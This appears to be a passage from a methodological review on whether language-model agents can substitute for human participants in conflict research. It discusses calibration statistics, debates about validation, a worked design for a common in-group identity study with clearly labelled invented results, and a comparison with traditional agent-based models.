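These formulas assume independent cases, but people who argue with each other affect each other's responses. A dispute has one outcome, so 200 people in pairs provide only 100 cases of settlement or failure. The relevant correlation is then between simulated and human outcomes across pairs. Agents have to predict which pairs will settle, and knowing how each person tends to behave may not be enough.

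If the outcome belongs to individuals, such as a rating of the other side, the members of a group still influence one another. When ratings within groups of *m* people have a correlation of ρ, *n* ratings carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gaertner and colleagues had 360 students in 60 sessions of six. With a correlation of 0.2 within sessions, which is an assumption, their ratings would be worth 360/2 = 180 independent ratings. If the outcome belonged to the whole session, such as whether the six agreed on a plan, there would be only 60 cases.

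It is unclear whether agents would predict groups better or worse than individuals. Averaging over six people removes some of the chance differences between them, which should make groups easier to predict. But an early insult can make one group behave differently from an otherwise similar one. The calibrated studies that Hullman and colleagues describe used individual decisions and survey answers, so they cannot settle the question.

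Chen, Guo and Li show that when a study measures the same groups before and after a treatment, the relevant correlation is between the changes in people and the changes in agents. A model might predict very well which boys at a summer camp are generally hostile, but if it cannot predict which of them become less hostile after the joint tasks, it adds little to an estimate of the tasks' effect.

Groups are expensive to recruit, so needing fewer of them would be especially useful. With a correlation of 0.7, 20 human groups would be as informative as about 39. But a correlation estimated from 20 groups is very uncertain. If the sample shows 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.37 to 0.87, which would make the 20 groups as informative as 23 to 83. The best weight is uncertain for the same reason.

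Because the residents of Abdurahman's simulated town interacted, the main experiment had only 40 independent cases, one per run. No human town matches these cases, so we cannot estimate a correction. Robbers Cave would provide one matching case. The jersey dispute is a more realistic candidate because KODIS contains thousands of human participants. However, Kwon and colleagues did not give each pair of agents a particular human pair's description, so we cannot calculate *r* from their published gaps.

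### The case for wider use

In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers underuse simulation. They name five problems with it: answers that are too uniform, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced in unhumanlike ways, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies.

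Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each agent the transcript of one interview. The agents predicted those people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Such detailed interviews could also help with calibration, because they may raise the correlation between each person's responses and the matching agent's. Another remedy is to ask the model to act as an expert and predict what people would do, rather than play a person. That might forecast settlement rates better, but researchers couldn't observe whether anger provokes anger, because there would be no simulated quarrel.

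Anthis and colleagues think simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. They expect that researchers will eventually run entire studies in simulation, including some that would be impossible with people, such as testing a major change in government policy. They ask researchers to publish simulated predictions and human experts' forecasts before collecting the human data.

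Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, start from the fact that language models learn the views and ways of speaking of many social groups. According to Hullman and colleagues, Kozlowski and Evans suggest that if simulated responses match human ones well in one context, this may justify simulation in others where human data are hard or impossible to get. Their examples include past attitudes and riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Abdurahman and colleagues defended their simulated town on similar grounds.

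They also list weaknesses of current models, including uniformity, disembodiment and a poor sense of time. Disembodiment is a serious weakness for testing some theories of conflict. The boys at Robbers Cave cooked together because they were hungry, whereas an agent can only write about hunger. A text simulation also lacks tone of voice and gesture, which can turn a remark into an insult.

The usual reply is that the savings disappear once researchers check the simulation properly. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that even if a simulation matches people well, researchers need enough human results to show that it does. It also questions whether anyone could accurately simulate a pattern of behaviour that no one has observed. Ludwig and colleagues similarly conclude that simulated subjects can "amplify" a small human sample but cannot fully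 replace it.

Kozlowski and Evans write that validation against human data "remains essential", and Anthis and colleagues say that only rigorous testing can show whether simulation works. They disagree with their critics mainly about how far a successful check generalizes. The critics' reply is strongest for experiments that nobody can run with people, which are also the ones where simulation is most attractive. For those experiments, the term in brackets in the calibration formula is missing, and good results from other experiments do not supply it.

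As a partial remedy, Anthis and colleagues propose testing the components of a large simulation on people. For a simulated town in conflict, researchers could check how people react to news of job losses, an insult from a stranger, and a friend's call for revenge. This would be much better than no check, but small errors can still grow once the simulated residents interact, so the simulation as a whole could be wrong.

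Anthis and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their best evidence. On one measure of how well forecasts matched the results of survey experiments, GPT-4 scored 91 per cent and laypeople 84 per cent, but Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict. A researcher would learn most from those results, which in the study of conflict would include cases like Sherif's 1953 camp.

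## What a convincing test of each theory would contain

Each of the four sets of simulations covers only part of the chain from situation to psychological state to behaviour. The table compares Chen and colleagues' mediations, Kwon and colleagues' jersey disputes, the simulated town in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), and Chen's small societies.

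| | Mediation | Jersey dispute | Simulated town | Arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Cause of the dispute; conflict style in other runs | Underlying model and assigned personality | Felt threat; later also housing and group size | Labels, past behaviour and the cost of giving |
| What they measured | Settlement, satisfaction, consensus, litigation risk | Anger, word use, strategy, outcome | Reported threat, in-group bias, hostile acts, activations | Points awarded; stated identification in some runs |
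| What the prompt supplied | The cause or the style | The grievance, priorities and personality | The feeling of threat, or its absence | Labels and a log of awards, real or scripted |
| Did people do the same task? | No | Yes, in 248 dialogues | No | No |
| Did the result hold across models? | Styles: broadly, on two models. Causes: tried on one | It differed between models | Tried on one | On most OpenAI models, but hardly at all on some of the newest |
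| Did it hold across wordings? | One wording | One wording | One wording of the threat | History effect: yes, on nine OpenAI models |

In all four studies, the conflict began with text that the researchers put in the prompt. The studies differ in which part of the causal chain they omit. AgentMediation has no measure of anger or shared identity, and the town has no competition to cause the threat. The jersey dispute has human data on both anger and outcomes, but everyone received the same grievance. Chen's scripted histories isolate causes best, but they had no human participants.

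### Which claims need which evidence

How much evidence a simulation needs depends on the claim it is used to support. The five claims below are ordered by how much they imply about people, from least to most.

1. **A fact about agents.** This takes repeated runs, several wordings and, for a general claim, several models. The layout of the prompt matters as well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. With one model, agents came to share a name in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described their persona and in none when a table did.
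2. **A hypothesis for later study.** One model may be enough, because the human study will decide. The researcher should still check for steering instructions, or the hypothesis may only repeat what the prompt said.
3. **A pilot of a design.** The agents only have to expose faults in the materials, such as an ambiguous question. Hazra and colleagues note that people who interpret a question differently may still pick the same point on the scale, so researchers should read the agents' reasoning as well as their answers.
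4. **An estimate of a human effect.** This requires human responses to the same material. Agents can add precision through calibration.
5. **Support for a theory of human conflict.** Besides the estimate, the researcher needs evidence from people that the intervening variable produced the effect, and a successful prediction that a rival theory does not share.

The benchmark similarly grades findings on three levels, with explicit thresholds. A finding is "exploratory" if it appears in one model. It is "robust" if it also keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of the altered versions, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs favour the opposite behaviour. To be "transferable", it must also match the human figure within a fixed margin, and the transcripts must fit the mechanism found in people. Among twelve fairly small models, only the formation of shared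 names was robust, and no finding was transferable. The three levels were not in the analysis plan deposited before the runs, and a threshold such as 80 per cent is a matter of judgement.

### Predictions that separate each theory from a rival

In the same benchmark's naming game, the order of the names hid a process of adjustment and made the agents appear to be retrieving an answer instead of negotiating one. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and with six models the agents agreed on the first name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could register agreement. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, five of these models still settled on the same name but took 75 to 129 interactions. Tests of conflict theories need similar controls to test the most plausible rival explanations.

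#### Moral emotions

The main alternative explanation to moral emotions is calculation, since even a calm person has practical reasons not to settle with a liar. A test of moral emotions has to remove those reasons.

Suppose a courier failed to deliver a participant's parcel, and a third party already holds $200 to settle the dispute. The courier offers the participant $150 and would keep $50. If the participant refuses, neither gets anything. Either way, the two will never deal with each other again. Half the participants learn that a flood destroyed the parcel, and half learn that the courier stole it. A person who cares only about money should accept in both cases. If participants who learn of the theft are angrier and refuse more often, they are giving up money to punish the courier, as the theory predicts. Frustration at the loss cannot explain the difference, because the loss is the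 same in both cases.

The result would count against the theory if the theft made people angrier but no more likely to refuse the money. If refusals rose but anger, contempt and disgust did not, something else would have caused them. The test has to compare averages, since an individual may feel angry and still take the money.

#### Realistic group conflict

Realistic group conflict theory has two important rivals. One holds that belonging to different groups is enough to produce bias, and the other that people become hostile when someone provokes them. The 1954 camp combined separate groups, competition and staged provocations, so it cannot distinguish the three explanations.

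A better experiment would put strangers into two groups with the same tasks. It would separately vary whether only one group or both can win the prize, and whether participants learn that the other group has damaged their work. The table shows what each explanation predicts for hostility if only that explanation applies.

| Change | Competition is the cause | Group membership is enough | Provocation is the cause |
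|---|---|---|---|
| Only one group can win | Rises | No change | No change |
| The other side has damaged their work | No change | No change | Rises |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case both changes could raise hostility. The researchers should also measure how participants treat members of the other group who took no part in the contest. The theory predicts hostility toward the whole group, including these members, whereas rivalry between individuals would give participants no reason to dislike them.

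The theory would lose support if groups of strangers competed for a prize they wanted, saw each other as obstacles and still remained as friendly as groups that could both win. Researchers should say in advance which earlier relationships, such as the friendships at the 1953 camp, would exempt a group from the prediction, because otherwise they could dismiss any friendly contest as an exception.

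#### Common in-group identity

A test of the common in-group identity model should change people's sense of who belongs together while keeping their goals the same, because Sherif's explanation is that bias falls when people share a goal. Bias might also fall because the treatment puts everyone in a better mood. Researchers can rule that out by including a third group that the shared identity excludes. A better mood should make people kinder to that group too, whereas a shared identity should not.

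The model would lose support if people came to feel like one group but still favoured their original group as much as before, or if bias fell by the same amount whether or not that feeling changed.

### A worked design for common in-group identity

In this invented study, two amateur choirs share a rehearsal hall and must divide the evenings, the storage space and a repair bill. Three people negotiate for each choir in a text chat. Each person's pay depends on their own choir's share, and the formula is the same in every condition. Using the same formula separates the effect of shared identity from that of cooperation, which the 1989 experiment by Gaertner and colleagues did not do.

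All six people first spend ten minutes in the chat. In half the sessions they invent one name for all six, and in the other half each trio invents its own. Nobody tells them how to feel about the other choir.

Both choirs then learn that they will each lose $1,500. In half the sessions of each kind, the hall's owner imposes the loss as a new charge. In the rest, each choir loses the money through a separate accident, such as a burst pipe that ruins its sheet music. The messages are the same length, and other readers have already confirmed that they seem equally serious, a control that AgentMediation lacked. Neither choir can reduce its loss by helping the other, so the charge gives them a common opponent but no common goal.

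#### Measuring identity and favouritism

The participants report whether the six of them feel like one group, two groups or separate individuals. Liu and colleagues' software can ask an agent this question without adding it to the agent's memory. People, however, will remember the question and may guess the hypothesis from it. The researchers therefore ask it before the negotiation in half the human sessions and only afterwards in the rest, to see whether asking it first changes the outcome.

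After the talks, each participant privately divides ten points between a member of their own choir and a member of the other, then another ten between a member of their own choir and a member of a third. Chen found that group bias that seemed to persist when labels were hidden was actually recognition of particular individuals, so the recipients are singers who did not negotiate. The researchers also record the settlement.

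The next table shows two invented sets of results. The gap is the points for a participant's own choir minus the points for the other choir.

| Names | Bad news | Model supported: felt like one group | Model supported: gap | Model not supported: felt like one group | Model not supported: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate accidents | 20% | 3.0 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Separate | Shared threat | 50% | 2.1 | 20% | 2.1 |
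| Joint | Separate accidents | 60% | 1.8 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Joint | Shared threat | 70% | 1.5 | 60% | 2.1 |

With separate names, the shared threat reduces the gap from 3.0 to 2.1 in both sets, so a study that varied only the threat and measured only favouritism could not tell the two sets apart. In the first set, favouritism falls whenever more people feel like one group. In the second, the joint name makes more people feel like one group, but favouritism does not fall. The threat does reduce favouritism in that set, even though it does not make more people feel like one group, perhaps because people now blame the owner instead of each other.

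#### The number of people

Each session counts as one case. Suppose the average gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across sessions. In the first set of results, the joint name reduces the gap by 0.9 points on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this reduction, a study would need about 156 sessions, or 936 people. If agents predicted the human sessions with a correlation of 0.5, calibration could reduce that to about 117 sessions.

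The threat also has a smaller effect when the choirs already have a joint name (0.3 points instead of 0.9). This fits the model, since most people in that case already feel like one group, but detecting the difference would take about 1,400 sessions. The researchers should instead base their main test on how much the name and the threat each change identity and favouritism on average.

It is harder to show that the joint name has practically no effect than to detect a large effect. Chen tested claims of this kind with equivalence tests, which require the whole confidence interval to lie within a margin, in that case one point either way. With a margin of half a point, the choir study would need about 550 sessions for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the name has practically no effect.

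#### The simulated sessions

The agents do the same task on three models from different developers, with five wordings of the prompt. The researchers run 50 sessions for each combination of model, wording and condition, for a total of 3,000. They report each model separately and call a result stable if it is in the predicted direction for at least four of the five wordings on every model. They also vary the layout of the prompt and the order of the options.

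In a convincing test, the scenario and the human results stay unpublished until the simulations are finished, and the models use weights fixed before the human study. The researchers register the predictions, the margin for "no effect" and the rules for excluding sessions before any session begins. In the benchmark of agent societies, the author deposited the plan about three hours before the first recorded run.

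The simulated sessions serve as a pilot and show whether the agents behave as the model predicts. Only the human sessions test the theory.

### The comparison with traditional agent-based models

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed, often without matching human data. In a traditional agent-based model, each agent follows a few written rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, two kinds of residents move house when too few of their neighbours are like them. Neighbourhoods can become sharply divided even if every resident would be content in a mixed one. Social scientists learned something about segregation from the model even though it didn't reproduce any actual city, so one might ask why simulations with language models need human participants.

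*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) argues that a simulation can earn trust in two ways. It can match a real system in the respects that matter for its purpose, which requires data, or it can be so simple that anyone can see why the result follows from the rules. Schelling's model is of the second kind. It shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any particular city, where discrimination by lenders or landlords may have been the cause.

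Language-model agents do not easily fit either route. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on texts that may describe the pattern under study. If two groups of agents become hostile, the researcher cannot list the assumptions that were sufficient to produce the hostility. Most such simulations also lack strong evidence of realism. Of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and most relied on a single run.

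Cost makes these problems harder to fix. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) estimate in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that a run with 100 agents would cost $5 on the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. GPT-4.1 was twenty times as expensive.

A simple rule can also be more accurate than a language model. In the benchmark's common-fund game, contributions under one such rule fell from 48 to 7 per cent of players' money, which matched the human decline better than the language models did. A reader can check how the rule works.

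Researchers can learn something about what drives language-model agents, so the contrast is not absolute. Chen did so by changing one feature of the history at a time, and Abdurahman and colleagues did so by altering the model's activations. Psychologists also run experiments on people without being able to fully inspect their reasoning. But the theory is about people, so a human response is evidence about them even when it is unexplained, whereas researchers need a further argument to treat an agent's unexplained response as evidence about people.

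Language models can also represent things that simple rules leave out, such as the stories people tell about a feud. Larooij and Törnberg therefore see a use for them in the early stages of developing a theory. A researcher might notice that agents in simulated talks keep returning to an old insult, then write that tendency as an explicit rule and run a rule-based model to see what it produces. That model would support the claim about what is sufficient to produce the outcome, and experiments with people could test whether the rule describes how they behave.

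### What a failed simulation shows

Suppose agents in the choir study say they feel like one group but still favour their own choir. The failed prediction relied on the theory, but also on the assumptions that the joint name changed the agents' sense of belonging, that their answers measured it, and that agents respond to belonging as people do. The theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the result does not show which.

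When agents failed to reduce their contributions to the common fund, the agents were at fault, because many experiments had already established that people do reduce theirs. A new prediction has no such record, so if agents fail to behave as predicted, it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the agents are wrong.

Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a simulation and field data can reveal which cultural or institutional features limit an explanation. It can do so only after the researcher has considered whether the model caused the mismatch. A mismatch that disappears with another model probably had little to do with the culture, and even one that persists across several models may come from a tendency they share from training, such as politeness.

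A researcher who credits the theory when a simulation succeeds and blames the model when it fails will never find evidence against the theory. Suppose each model has a 30 per cent chance of producing the expected effect for reasons unrelated to the theory. If the models' results are independent, a researcher who tries up to five models and reports the first success has an 83 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.7⁵).

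A fairer procedure is to set an entry test before the main runs and report every model that passes, whatever its results. The test should not depend on the theory's prediction. In the choir study, a model would pass only if agents with separate names moderately favoured their own choir. Agents who never favour their own choir have no bias to reduce, and agents who always give it everything may not show a small change in bias. On several of Chen's models, agents who had seen each group favour itself gave their own group every point they gave away.

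If a model passes the entry test but the theory's prediction still fails, the researchers have learned something about those agents and have a reason to examine the theory's assumptions before paying for 156 human sessions.

A failed test can be more informative with a rule-based model. If researchers write the theory's assumptions as rules and the expected reduction in bias does not follow, they can conclude without human data that the theory is incomplete as stated.
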